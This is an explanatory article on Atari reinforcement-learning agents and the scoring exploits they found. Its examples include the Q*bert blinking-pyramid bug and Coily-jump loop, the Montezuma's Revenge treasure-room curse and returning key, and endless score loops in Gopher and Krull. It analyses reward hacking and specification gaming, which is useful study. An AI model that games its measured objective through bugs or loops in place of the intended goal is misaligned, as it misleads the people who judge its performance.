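# Exploits and degenerate strategies found by Atari-playing agents

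## How Atari agents are trained and which number they maximize

An Atari-playing agent is a computer program that learns to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, by trying joystick moves and registering which ones earn points. The general method is called reinforcement learning. The program receives a number after each move, and a training procedure adjusts the program to collect a higher total. Nobody shows it how to play or gives it the rules. Since the early 2010s, researchers have used Atari games as a common test for such programs, partly because the games vary widely and partly because people with no stake in the research designed them.

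A minority of Atari agents have scored highly in ways the game's designers did not intend, by triggering a bug, repeating a sequence of moves that keeps earning points, or playing without a rule that any human player would consider central. Whether such an agent has succeeded at its task depends on which number its training maximizes, and that number usually differs from the score on the screen.

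### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the ALE, the software on which nearly all of this research runs. The ALE is built on Stella, an open-source program that emulates the console on a modern computer. It gives the agent a screen image, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and the agent responds with one of 18 joystick actions: nine stick positions, each with or without the button. The emulated console draws 60 images, or frames, per second. After each step, the ALE reads the game's score and gives the agent a reward, typically the change in score since the previous step. One play-through, called an episode, begins when the software resets the game and normally ends at game over.

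Researchers then judge the agent by the plain sum of those rewards over an episode, which is the final score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warned in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that this sum is not necessarily a sign of progress in AI, since in some games an agent can maximize it by "getting stuck" in a loop of small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the goal. They still kept the measure because everybody else used it.

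The original ALE also has almost no randomness. The same actions from the same starting state produce the same game, frame for frame, so an agent can in principle score well by memorizing a sequence of moves without reacting to the screen.

### What a Deep Q-Network learns

The best-known learner on the ALE is DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, or DQN. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) tested it on seven games, and DeepMind published a fuller version in 2015. The network maps raw pixels to joystick actions without a hand-designed description of the game, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls end-to-end learning. Its input is the last four images the agent saw, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked so that movement is visible.

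The network outputs one number, the Q-value, for each available action. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards, where the return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counted for less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except for a share of moves it makes at random so that it tries things it otherwise never would. In the 2013 experiments, that share fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames and was 5% when the researchers measured the scores.

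Training pushes each Q-value towards a target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed the action, and s′ is the resulting situation. The "max" term is the largest Q-value among all actions a′ available in s′, which is the network's current estimate of how good the new situation is. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks that estimate a little because it concerns later rewards. The result, y, is the target for Q(s, a), and training changes the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the two. If the episode ended at this step, there are no later rewards, so the target is r.

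Only the reward r in the target comes from the game. The rest is the network's own estimate, so the effect of a reward spreads gradually back to the Q-values of the moves that led up to it. Two techniques keep training stable. A replay memory stores the last million steps, and the training procedure samples from it at random because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from in order. A target network, which is an older copy of the network, computes the "max" term so that the target stays fixed between updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) updates this copy every 10,000 steps.

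Training a DQN reduces the error in its predicted Q-values, and the agent picks the action with the highest prediction. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), who rebuilt the agent from scratch, show in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* that reducing this error can make the policy worse. Suppose the true Q-values of two actions are 2 and 3. A network that estimates them as 0 and 1 picks the better action. If further training moves the estimates to 2 and 1, the total squared error drops from 8 to 4, but the agent now picks the worse action. The risk is greatest when the choice of action affects only distant rewards, because the Q-values are then close together and a tiny error can change the choice.

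This makes scores fluctuate during training. Roderick and colleagues describe Breakout agents that average over 400 points and then, after more training, only around 200. In 2015, DeepMind dealt with this by saving the weights that did best in testing and reporting their results. A published DQN score therefore comes from the best point in a training run and may be well above the score at the end.

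### From the score on the screen to the number in training

Five steps separate the game's score from the number that a DQN learns to predict.

Scores differ widely in scale between Atari games, which makes it hard to train one network design on all the games with the same settings. Mnih and colleagues therefore used reward clipping, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training and leaving zeros unchanged. In later descriptions, each reward is clipped to the range from −1 to +1, which has the same effect when scores are whole numbers. Mnih and colleagues noted in their 2013 paper that a clipped agent can't tell a large reward from a small one. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating a pellet and eating a ghost count the same. One alternative, used by the ALE's first learning agents, was to divide every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward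 received, which keeps rewards in proportion.

Frame skip sets how often the agent chooses an action. A DQN chooses one every fourth frame and the software repeats it on the frames between, so the agent makes 15 decisions per second. This saves computation, since running the emulator takes far less than running the network. Mnih and colleagues used every third frame for Space Invaders, because its lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible to an agent looking at every fourth. Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, report that repeating an action for up to 180 frames, or three seconds, has given better results in some games, and that other researchers have built agents that learn how long to repeat each action. They explain that a longer skip leaves fewer decisions between a move and its consequences, which makes learning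 easier. That gain has to outweigh the harm from moves the agent cannot take back in time.

Discounting changes the number most. The usual value of γ for this family of agents is 0.99, and it sounds like patience. It applies per decision, though, and at 15 decisions per second it wears away fast. The customary measure of how far ahead such an agent looks is

1 / (1 − γ) = 1 / 0.01 = 100 decisions, or 100 / 15 ≈ 6.7 seconds.

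With γ = 0.99, a reward's weight falls gradually the further away it is. A reward 100 decisions away still has about 37% of its full weight, while one 30 seconds away, or 450 decisions, has a weight of 0.99^450, about 0.011. Frame skip affects how much game time this discounting covers. With the same γ and no frame skip, 100 decisions would take 1.7 seconds instead of 6.7.

According to Machado and colleagues, agents in practice reach higher undiscounted scores when they train on the discounted sum of rewards, and discounting discourages them from putting off scoring. This is a sound reason to discount, but it means that researchers judge every DQN agent on a different sum from the one it learned to maximize, expecting that training on one will also raise the other.

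Many Atari games give the player several lives and end only when the last one is lost. The fourth step is to treat the loss of any life as the end of the episode, which DeepMind did when training the 2015 DQN but not when evaluating it. The target for a time step on which the agent loses a life is therefore y = r, which leaves out any reward the agent might have earned with its next life. Roderick and colleagues call this treatment of lives "essential" for matching the published results. In their Breakout runs, the agent trained with it learned much faster at first, but an agent trained without it had reached similar, more erratic scores about halfway through. On Seaquest, the agent trained with it stayed well ahead throughout.

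Treating a lost life as the end of a training episode gives the agent a limited incentive to stay alive. With clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, no situation can have a return above 100 (a reward of 1 at every decision forever), so losing a life lowers the return by at most 100, and by nothing if the agent expects no further points. Roderick and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the rule when they read it as an instruction to avoid losing a life no matter what. A more important consequence is that an agent trained this way cannot learn when losing a life would lead to more points afterwards. Roderick and colleagues thought it hard to imagine a game in which dying would be the best policy, but Q*bert later turned out to be one.

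Machado and colleagues recommended ending episodes only at game over, because the life count is game-specific information of questionable usefulness. *Dopamine* (2018), a widely used software package for this kind of agent, does not end episodes at the loss of a life by default, on the grounds that doing so helps in some of the simpler games but hurts in others, where the agent cannot learn what losing a life leads to. Of the two games Roderick and colleagues compared, Seaquest was more complex and gained more from the rule. This fits Dopamine's explanation poorly, though two games are too few to settle the matter.

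The ALE has capped the length of episodes from the start because an agent could play games such as Tennis forever by refusing to serve. Bellemare and colleagues called this a "degenerate agent" and stopped play after 18,000 frames, or five minutes. The later convention is 108,000 frames, or half an hour, and researchers still dispute whether that is long enough. The cap has little effect on what a DQN learns, because half an hour is about 270 times the 6.7 seconds over which its rewards keep most of their weight. It does affect the reported score. If an agent has found an endless source of points, its score is the points it gets per minute multiplied by the minutes allowed, so the score depends on the cap as much as on the agent.

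*Rainbow* (2017), an agent that combined several improvements on DQN, still clipped rewards, repeated each action four times, ended training episodes when a life was lost and capped episodes at 108,000 frames. Later work differed most openly on whether to end episodes at a lost life, so two agents with "DQN" in their name may have trained under opposite rules. Explaining why an agent threw its lives away requires first checking which rule it trained under.

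### Learners without Q-values

An evolution strategy (ES) needs almost none of this. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) ran a very simple one on eight Atari games in *Back to Basics*. They started with a network of about 1.7 million random weights, made 798 copies, each with a different random change to the weights, let every copy play one game, and ranked the copies by final score. A weighted average of the best 50 became the next network, and the cycle repeated. The procedure doesn't assign credit to individual moves, so it needs neither Q-values nor a discount factor, and points scored in the twentieth minute count as much as points scored in the first second. It also needs no clipping, because only the ranking matters. They let play continue after a death specifically so that the method could find strategies spanning several lives, and capped each game at 25,000 decisions, or about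 28 minutes. Their network has nearly the same design as DQN's and also takes the action with the highest output, but its outputs, unlike DQN's, are not estimates of anything.

Policy-gradient agents, such as A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), train a network that outputs a probability for each action. Training raises the probability of actions that led to a higher return than expected. These agents usually discount rewards as DQN does, but they do not choose actions by comparing Q-values.

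### Bugs, loops and things never learned

Accounts of strange Atari play tend to run together behaviours with quite different causes.

An agent uses a bug when it scores through a fault, or at least an unintended feature, in the game, the emulator or the scoring. Even a simple learner can do this. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier agents, evolved separately for each game, that used the emulator's reset function to train repeatedly on identical sequences and learned to exploit design flaws in several games. Machado and colleagues built a program called the Brute to show how well an agent can score by mere repetition. It replays the best sequence of moves found so far and occasionally tries a variation. It uses the screen only to label a place in its record of past games. On Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for a DQN with the same amount of play.

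They then added sticky actions, which give the emulator a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the previous action instead of executing the new one. The Brute fell to 308 points and the DQN only to 3,123. The Brute was exploiting the emulator's determinism, while the DQN mostly was not. Sticky actions help guard against exploits that depend on exact timing, but not against those that work whenever the agent reaches the right part of the screen.

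An agent can get into a score loop without exploiting any fault. If the game gives points for something repeatable, such as hitting an enemy that comes back, the agent can keep collecting them without getting any further. Whether this is a mistake depends on the number the agent is trained to maximize, and DQN's settings favour loops surprisingly strongly. A loop that yields one clipped point every four seconds, or every 60 decisions, has a return of 0.99^60 + 0.99^120 + 0.99^180 + ..., or about 1.2. Suppose the way forward brings no points for 30 seconds, but then leads to the maximum clipped reward of 1 at every decision forever. Those rewards are worth 100 to an agent that has reached them, but only 100 × 0.011, or about 1.1, to an agent 30 seconds away. A DQN with perfect Q-values would therefore stay in the loop, even if the unclipped score beyond it were a thousand times larger. An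 evolution strategy, which ranks final scores, would favour the way forward, provided that one of its random variations ever got across.

An agent that fails to learn part of a game falls short even on the number it is trained to maximize. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, none of their learning agents did as well as a baseline that never acted and so lost no points. Winning a single point in Tennis takes a fairly elaborate series of movements, whereas avoiding the loss of points is easy. Not playing is therefore very probably a local optimum, where small changes make the result worse and the better policy is too different to find through random moves.

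Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) point out in *Graying the black box* that surfacing in Seaquest refills the submarine's air supply if it has picked up a diver but loses a life if it hasn't, and only a few pixels show the difference. Two nearly identical images therefore require opposite actions, and a network that treats similar images alike will get one of them wrong.

A loop and a failure to learn can look the same on video, since in both the agent stays where it is and ignores the rest of the game. The behaviour is a failure to learn if a policy with a higher return existed under the same clipping, discount factor and rule about lives. If no such policy existed, more training or better exploration would not change the behaviour, and only a change to those settings or to the game could. A bug can be involved in either case, or can itself make a loop possible, so its presence has to be checked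 separately by examining how the game works.

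## Q*bert: a scoring bug and a loop of deliberate deaths

The best-known exploit by an Atari agent used a bug in Q*bert to score nearly a million points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained the agent with an evolution strategy, which has no Q-values, so the case is not direct evidence about what a DQN would do. The same experiment produced an agent that repeatedly jumped off the edge of the playing field.

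### The rules and the points

In Q*bert, the player hops a small orange character around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the round ends once every cube has the target colour. The Atari 2600 version dates from 1983 and has six rows, one fewer than the arcade original, according to Arcade History's *Q\*bert [Model PB5360]*. Six rows make 21 cubes. The player starts with four lives and loses one by jumping off the pyramid or running into certain creatures. The most dangerous is Coily, a snake that hatches from a purple ball and chases the character. To get rid of it, the player waits until it is close and then leaves the pyramid on a flying disc, so that the snake leaps after the character and falls.

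Parker Brothers' *Q bert 1988 Atari 2600 instruction manual* (1988) lists 25 points for each cube changed to the target colour, 500 for luring Coily off the pyramid and 3,100 for completing a round. Clearing the first pyramid is therefore worth 21 × 25 + 3,100 = 3,625 points, and luring Coily off once is worth as much as changing 20 cubes. The player gets an extra life after the first five rounds and another after every four rounds from then on, but none for scoring points.

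### The experiment

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, with three training runs per game. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours. In each cycle, one processor tested the current network and the other 399 each tested two altered copies of it, for a total of 798 copies. A thousand cycles come to about 800,000 games. At the end of each run, the trained network played 30 test games, each starting with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, so that the games would not all begin identically.

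They did not clip rewards, and they let play continue after a death. Without clipping, a single kill of Coily was enough to rank a copy above another that had changed 19 more cubes. Clipping would have made the kill count the same as changing one cube. Their agents also went after large single rewards in Space Invaders and Alien. The update used only the copies' ranking, so by their weight formula, the best copy contributed about 8% of the change to the next network whether it had won by 25 points or 900,000.

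The three runs averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points per game. After at most a fifth of the computing time, the best run was at 8,000. The researchers also rebuilt a more elaborate evolution strategy from the AI company OpenAI and gave it the same computing time. It reached 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300. *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021) lists 13,455 for a human player and 164 for random moves.

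The standard deviation of the scores in the second run was only 6 points. Every award in the game is a multiple of 25, so 28 of the 30 games probably ended on 16,675 points and the other two on 16,650, which matches both the average and the standard deviation. That agent was playing almost the same game every time. The standard deviation was 4,094 points in the third run and 433,050 in the first, where it was far more than the average score.

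### Jumping off with the snake

One agent collected some points at the start and then left the first pyramid unfinished. It waited until Coily was next to it, then jumped off the edge. Coily followed and died, the agent got the points for the kill, and the agent repeated this again and again.

The loop relies on a known bug. For some reason the game does not count this particular jump as a lost life, so the agent can repeat it indefinitely. In the first version of their paper, from February 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent loses a life each time but earns enough points from the kill to gain a new one. That can't be right, because the game gives extra lives for completed rounds, not for points. They corrected the explanation in the version they presented at a conference later that year. Journalists had repeated the original explanation, including BBC News in *AI finds novel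 way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, and it is still the usual way to tell the story.

Human players had their own version of the trick. Atari Compendium, a reference site for collectors, lists a bug that lets a player jump off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, without losing a life. The player can run the score counter past its limit without leaving the first pyramid. The agent instead jumped off to the left, from a cube near the top. In mckafka99's forum thread *Qbert infinite points* (2018), a player called FujiSkunk said the jump from the top works every time.

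The character therefore dies on the screen, but the agent loses nothing, so the loop is a weaker counterexample than it first seemed to the assumption that dying is never the best policy. Ending training episodes when a life is lost relies on that assumption. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a better counterexample, in which an agent dies deliberately in Road Runner.

The loop isn't especially good play either, because clearing the first pyramid earns as many points as seven kills, and an agent that could clear pyramids reliably would do better by moving on. The loop suits an agent that can handle Coily but tends to die soon after the first round. Small random changes to such an agent's network are unlikely to produce a much better player in one step. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say which run found the loop, so its score is uncertain.

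### The blinking pyramid

The other agent completed the first pyramid and then kept hopping from cube to cube, apparently at random. The second round never started. Instead, the cubes blinked and the score climbed to nearly 1 million before the 28-minute time limit ended the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they did not know why this happened.

The trick often failed. In 22 of the 30 test games, the same network got a low score, and the only difference between the games was how they started. Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q\*bert* was wrong to report that the agent exploited the bug every time it played. The paper does not list the individual scores, but the average gives them away. If the 22 low games averaged about 8,000 points, the other eight must have averaged

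(30 × 263,242 − 22 × 8,000) / 8 ≈ 965,000.

The guess of 8,000 hardly matters. With 0 or 16,000 in its place, the result moves by only 22,000. A mixture of eight games at 965,000 and 22 at 8,000 would have a spread of

(965,000 − 8,000) × √(8/30 × 22/30) ≈ 423,000,

close to the 433,050 in the paper. The headline average of 263,242 is therefore a score that the agent probably never got in any game. It either triggered the bug and scored close to a million or played an ordinary, fairly weak game.

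At 965,000 points in 28 minutes, the bug pays about 580 points per second, or 39 per decision.

In LS650's forum thread *AI beats Qbert in all new way* (2018), a player who had watched the video described the character jumping off the bottom row three times in quick succession and then finishing the pyramid on its last life. Each new life begins on the top cube after a fall, so the jumps may have served as a quick way back to the top. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that another agent, Go-Explore, learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge for much the same reason. If the player's description is accurate, this route to the bug depended on training games continuing after a death, because otherwise no copy of the agent would have received credit for anything after the first jump.

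### Whose bug it was

MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that’s by cheating* (2018) described the find as a reminder that people may need to limit the strategies an AI may use. BBC News reported that no human player was believed to have found the trick before, and quoted Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original. Davis said the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" but doubted that the arcade version would do the same. He had not written the Atari version, which Arcade History credits to Dave Hampton, and he told the BBC that he did not know its code, so his remark doesn't help explain the bug.

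Several players suspected that the bug was in the emulator, an old version of Stella that the ALE runs, rather than in the game itself. That suspicion faded within weeks, when a player called gsampson35 reported in the mckafka99 thread that he had reproduced the blinking pyramid on his own console. Chrabaszcz and colleagues linked to a video of such a reproduction in the conference version of their paper.

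The bug is in the game itself, but the timing that triggers it seems to differ slightly on the ALE. According to Atari Compendium, a player who repeats the agent's moves exactly on a console or in Stella sees a red Coily appear, and then the next round starts as usual. To stay on the blinking pyramid, the player has to pause briefly after completing the round before jumping.

Some players also disputed that the bug was new. FujiSkunk recalled running into it often enough to recognize it as a bug. It always happened after he moved the joystick while the game was still adding up the end-of-round bonus, and always with Coily on the board. He usually fell off before he noticed any extra points. His account is weaker evidence because he gave it after the bug had been in the news, but both conditions fit the only detailed explanation offered so far.

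A player called ChildOfCv posted this explanation in the LS650 thread in July 2020 after working through how the game uses its memory. The game stores the horizontal positions of falling objects in a short list, with one entry per row of the pyramid. The next place in memory holds the countdown for the end-of-round bonus, and the next round begins when that countdown reaches zero. Coily sometimes moves two squares at once because of a separate, known bug. In the agent's game, the round ended with the character on the bottom row and Coily just above. ChildOfCv guesses that a double move then put Coily in a seventh row, which does not exist. From there, the game keeps writing Coily's position over the countdown, so it never reaches zero and the next round never begins.

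This would explain why the game keeps awarding the bonus and why Coily disappears from the screen but can still be heard. But ChildOfCv called it "just a theory" and had not yet checked it against the memory of a running game.

### Endless loops in other games

Earlier evolved agents had also found ways to score indefinitely. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) tested four methods of evolving neural networks on 61 Atari games. Each run bred 150 generations of 100 networks, and a network's fitness was its score in a single game. In Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull, networks found scoring loops that would have gone on forever if the researchers hadn't stopped every game after 50,000 frames, or about 14 minutes.

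Two of the four methods produced these loops. Conventional neuroevolution (CNE) changes the weights of a network with a fixed layout, while HyperNEAT evolves a small network that generates the weights of the one that plays. For each loop, the table gives the highest score that Hausknecht and colleagues list for the method that found it. The descriptions of the agents' behavior come from the videos and notes on the project's web page, UT Austin's *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*. SARSA(λ) is an older value-based learner.

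| Game | Method | What the agent repeats | Score | SARSA(λ) | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | HyperNEAT | Guards its last carrot by hitting the gopher with a shovel | 6,252 | 1,288 | 213 |
| Elevator Action | CNE | Jumps and ducks to dodge bullets while defeating enemies | 32,460 | 3,221 | 4,027 |
| Krull | HyperNEAT | Gains a life on one screen, loses it on a later one and returns to the first | 23,890 | 3,372 | 1,780 |

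The three loops have different causes. The Gopher agent simply plays the game well, with reactions a person could hardly sustain for long. In Elevator Action, the character sometimes survives after a bullet hits it and the death animation begins, which the researchers suspected was a bug.

In Krull, the agent gets an extra life for surviving the "Widow of the Web", loses it while crossing a desert on horseback and ends up back at the web. The extra life replaces the one lost, which people mistakenly believe also happens in Q*bert. Hausknecht and colleagues considered Krull's loop a design flaw, and noted that most Atari games avoid it by giving extra lives at score thresholds that get increasingly far apart.

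Endless loops don't always score well. The loop in Gopher earned about 450 points per minute, while the blinking pyramid in Q*bert earned nearly 35,000. A program that searched ahead in the emulator scored 20,560 in Gopher, more than three times as much as the loop.

The SARSA(λ) scores come from the first ALE experiments, which stopped play after five minutes, so the comparison favours the evolved agents. Even multiplied by 2.8 to allow for the longer games, the SARSA(λ) scores are well below those from the loops. SARSA(λ) was weak at most of these games and did worse than random moves in Elevator Action, so it may never have played well enough to reach a loop. The comparison therefore doesn't show that value-based learners avoid loops.

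### Whether a DQN would do the same

The jump with Coily should not appeal to a DQN. Clipping reduces the 500 points for the kill to 1, the same as for a cube. Suppose the agent could repeat the trick every ten seconds, or every 150 decisions, which is probably generous. With γ = 0.99, the whole endless loop would have a return of

0.99^150 + 0.99^300 + 0.99^450 + ... ≈ 0.28.

A single unchanged cube one second away is worth 0.99^15, or about 0.86. A DQN with accurate Q-values would therefore go to that cube, then the next, until it completed the round. The game does not deduct a life here, so ending training episodes at a lost life makes no difference, provided the ALE's life count matches the game's.

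By contrast, a DQN that came across the blinking pyramid would have a strong incentive to learn the bug. The game adds the end-of-round bonus to the score bit by bit, so the agent still receives a steady stream of rewards after clipping. If each increment were 100 points (a figure chosen only for illustration), the agent would receive a clipped reward of 1 about every 2.6 decisions, for a return of about 38. This is a large value for an agent whose return can never exceed 100, and the rewards start immediately, so discounting barely reduces it. One full-length game on the blinking pyramid would also fill 2.5% of a DQN's replay memory with these rewards.

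The obstacle for an agent is finding the bug. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, note that several of DQN's successors kept its rule of ending a training episode at the first lost life. Agents trained under that rule could not learn to deliberately lose three lives on the way to a huge score, so they would have to trigger the bug within a single life. That may well be possible, since FujiSkunk did not think the bug depended on the number of lives.

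Published scores give only indirect evidence. In the comparison in *CoBERL* (2021), a later value-based agent called R2D2 averaged 25,375 points on Q*bert. If even one game in 30 had reached 965,000, that game alone would have added about 32,000 to the average, so it is very unlikely that R2D2 was using the bug in that comparison. *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* tested four agents designed to explore, which scored only between 3,588 and 4,275.

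These results cover a few agents under particular settings, and evolution strategies usually missed the bug too. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran two evolution strategies three times each, and only one of the six runs found it. The best evolved agent of Hausknecht and colleagues scored 2,165 on Q*bert. If value-based agents had the same one-in-six chance of finding the bug, three training runs would still all miss it more than half the time.

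## Montezuma's Revenge and faults in the emulator

An agent needs luck to find a bug, and in Montezuma's Revenge it also needs luck to score any points. The highest-scoring programs have found several of the game's bugs, but none of these programs is a plain value-based agent. Value-based agents have run into other faults on the ALE, which freeze a game or garble its score and earn no points.

### Why a DQN scores nothing

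In Montezuma's Revenge, the player leads an explorer through three levels of 24 rooms each, collecting keys and treasure and avoiding traps and creatures. The first points come from a key in the first room. To get it, the explorer climbs down a ladder, jumps to a rope, climbs down a second ladder, jumps over a skull and climbs a third ladder. The explorer must then go back the way it came and leave through one of two locked doors, as *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) explains. After most mistakes, the player loses a life and the explorer restarts where it entered the room.

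In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) calculate the chance of reaching the key by multiplying the chances of completing each of these five stages. As an illustration, if random moves had a 10% chance at every stage, one attempt in 100,000 would succeed. Their own estimate is that random moves earn a reward about once in half a million steps, or roughly nine hours of play at 15 decisions per second.

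With the 2013 settings, a DQN's share of random moves falls to 10% within a million frames, or 250,000 decisions, which is half as many as random play needs on average to find a single reward. From then on the agent mostly follows its Q-values, which contain no information yet. As long as every reward is 0, a network that outputs 0 for every action has no training error to correct. Even if the agent reached the key by luck, that reward would be one step among a million in the replay memory. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames.

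Value-based learning can get further when the agent also receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, a DQN with this bonus averaged 3,439 points after 100 million frames.

### The key that comes back

Salimans and Chen got around the exploration problem by starting the agent close to the reward. They recorded one game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. The agent began training near the end of this recording. Each time at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the recording from the current starting point on, that point moved a little earlier, until it reached the beginning of the game. The time needed to learn a sequence of moves this way grows with the square of its length instead of exponentially.

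The agent was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method like A3C rather than a value-based one. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of play. The agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes. Some runs never converged, according to OpenAI's announcement of the result, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018).

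The agent scored higher than the recording by picking up more diamonds. After enough time had passed, a key also reappeared, which Salimans and Chen had not known could happen, and the agent used it to take a different route from the one in the recording. This happens at 4:25 in a double-speed video, almost nine minutes into the game. Training rewarded the score, not similarity to the recording, so it did not discourage the detour.

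Sources disagree about whether the game or the emulator makes the key return. The paper calls the returning key "a feature of the game that was unknown to us", while the notes published with the code, OpenAI's *atari reset*, call it "a flaw in the emulator". The paper's explanation seems more likely, because a key that returns after a wait suggests a timer in the game's own program. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) also report in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that the key in the first room comes back after a delay, but they used the ALE too, so only a test on a real console would settle the question.

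The agent relied much more heavily on another property of the ALE, its lack of randomness. Its average score fell to 10,000 with sticky actions and to 8,400 with random moves 1% of the time. Starting the game with up to 30 idle moves barely lowered its score, so it had learned to react to the screen rather than replay a memorized sequence. However, it could do this only in situations very close to those in the recording.

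### The treasure room

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) splits the problem into a search phase and a training phase. The search uses no neural network. It keeps an archive of situations, each with the best route found to it, and identifies a situation by the game image shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels. It repeatedly restores the emulator to an archived situation, takes up to 100 random actions from there and adds any new situations to the archive. A route replaces an older one to the same situation if it has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps. The training phase then uses PPO and Salimans and Chen's method to train a network on the best routes, with sticky actions added so that the network learns to cope with them.

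Each level ends in a treasure room, which the player normally leaves automatically after a short time. A certain sequence of moves triggers a bug called the "treasure room curse", in which the game never moves on and gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Atari Compendium lists this bug, so it is very probably in the game, not the emulator.

Of 100 searches, 57 completed the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. This happened because the treasure room looks much the same however many gems the player has collected, and under the rule for replacing routes, a route with one more gem kept replacing the one before it.

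To keep the bug from inflating their results, Ecoffet and colleagues trained their networks only on routes that had reached the highest level found in the search that produced them. A player stuck in a treasure room cannot reach that level, so the networks' average score of 43,763 points does not come from the bug.

In a second version, the programmers specified the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys as the details that matter to the search. This version prioritized situations in the highest level reached so far, so it spent less time in the treasure rooms, and none of its highest-scoring routes used the bug. The scoring was the same in both versions. The trained networks averaged 666,474 points, and the best run reached 18,003,200 in 28.7 hours of play, compared with a human record of 1,219,200. The levels after the third are nearly identical, so an agent that can clear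 them can keep scoring indefinitely without any bug.

*First return, then explore*, the later journal article, gives averages of 43,791 and 1,731,645 for the corresponding versions. It also describes two faults in the ALE. When the score passes a million, the counter restarts from zero and the ALE registers a loss of a million points, which the researchers corrected with a patch. The other fault concerns the last life and does not occur in the original game.

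Mhammedi and Cohan found another bug, in what they call the middle room, where a player can collect a key and its reward over and over. Their search runs many copies of the game with mostly random moves and regularly moves copies to the position of the highest-scoring one. If a single copy entered such a loop, the search would soon move all the others there. They prevented this by treating a copy that entered the loop as dead. Networks they then trained with PPO averaged 196,312 points.

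All these systems combine PPO with a starting point that a DQN doesn't have, either a recorded game or a search that can restore earlier positions. They show that the bugs pay, but not that a DQN would find them. If it did reach the treasure room, it would have good reason to stay. Suppose a gem appeared every two seconds, or every 30 decisions. With clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, the endless supply would have a return of

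0.99^30 + 0.99^60 + 0.99^90 + ... ≈ 2.8.

Ecoffet and colleagues say that rewards elsewhere in Montezuma's Revenge are hundreds of precise moves apart. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 300 decisions away is worth only 0.99^300, or about 0.05.

### Frozen games and false penalties

Toromanoff and colleagues found a different kind of fault when they let value-based agents play without a time limit. They tested Rainbow and their own variant, Rainbow-IQN, which predicts the range of possible returns more flexibly. BattleZone regularly froze and the episode never ended, and the same thing happened less often in Yar's Revenge. Even 20 hours of random moves in a frozen game brought neither a reward nor a game over. They blamed the emulator and thought other games probably froze too, since they had found these cases by chance.

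A freeze can ruin a training run by filling the replay memory with images of the frozen game. A DQN's memory holds one million steps, and twenty hours of play is 1.08 million decisions, so after a freeze that long the network would train only on those images.

The agents froze BattleZone by accident. A frozen game has a return of 0, while an agent that keeps playing can score points, so accurate Q-values would steer the agent away from any move that visibly leads to a freeze. The treasure room bug gives rewards, which raise the estimated value of the moves that trigger it. Training therefore teaches an agent to use bugs that give rewards, while bugs that only stall the game waste training time or distort the results.

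This holds only if the agent can expect to gain points by playing on. In Pitfall, another game with very few rewards, random moves lose points far more often than they gain them, and Ecoffet and colleagues describe agents that learned to stand still or pace back and forth near the start. Such an agent would do as well in a frozen game as by standing still, and could learn to cause a freeze if it found out how.

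The score rollover described in *First return, then explore* also occurs in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender. In Asterix, the scores of Toromanoff and colleagues' agent rose to a million and then fluctuated between zero and a million, even though the agent was playing almost perfectly. A weaker agent could therefore get a higher published score. Reward clipping reduces the false penalty of a million points to −1 in training, the same as any other loss of points, so the rollover affects evaluation almost entirely. Without clipping, an agent would have a strong reason to stop scoring just short of a million.

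The emulator may be only partly responsible for this. The human records that Toromanoff and colleagues list for Beam Rider, Chopper Command and Seaquest are all exactly 999,999, which suggests that many of these score counters also reach their limit on the console. The ALE wrongly treats the reset as a loss of points. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend ignoring any reward below −1,000, because none of the 61 games they tested has a genuine penalty that large.

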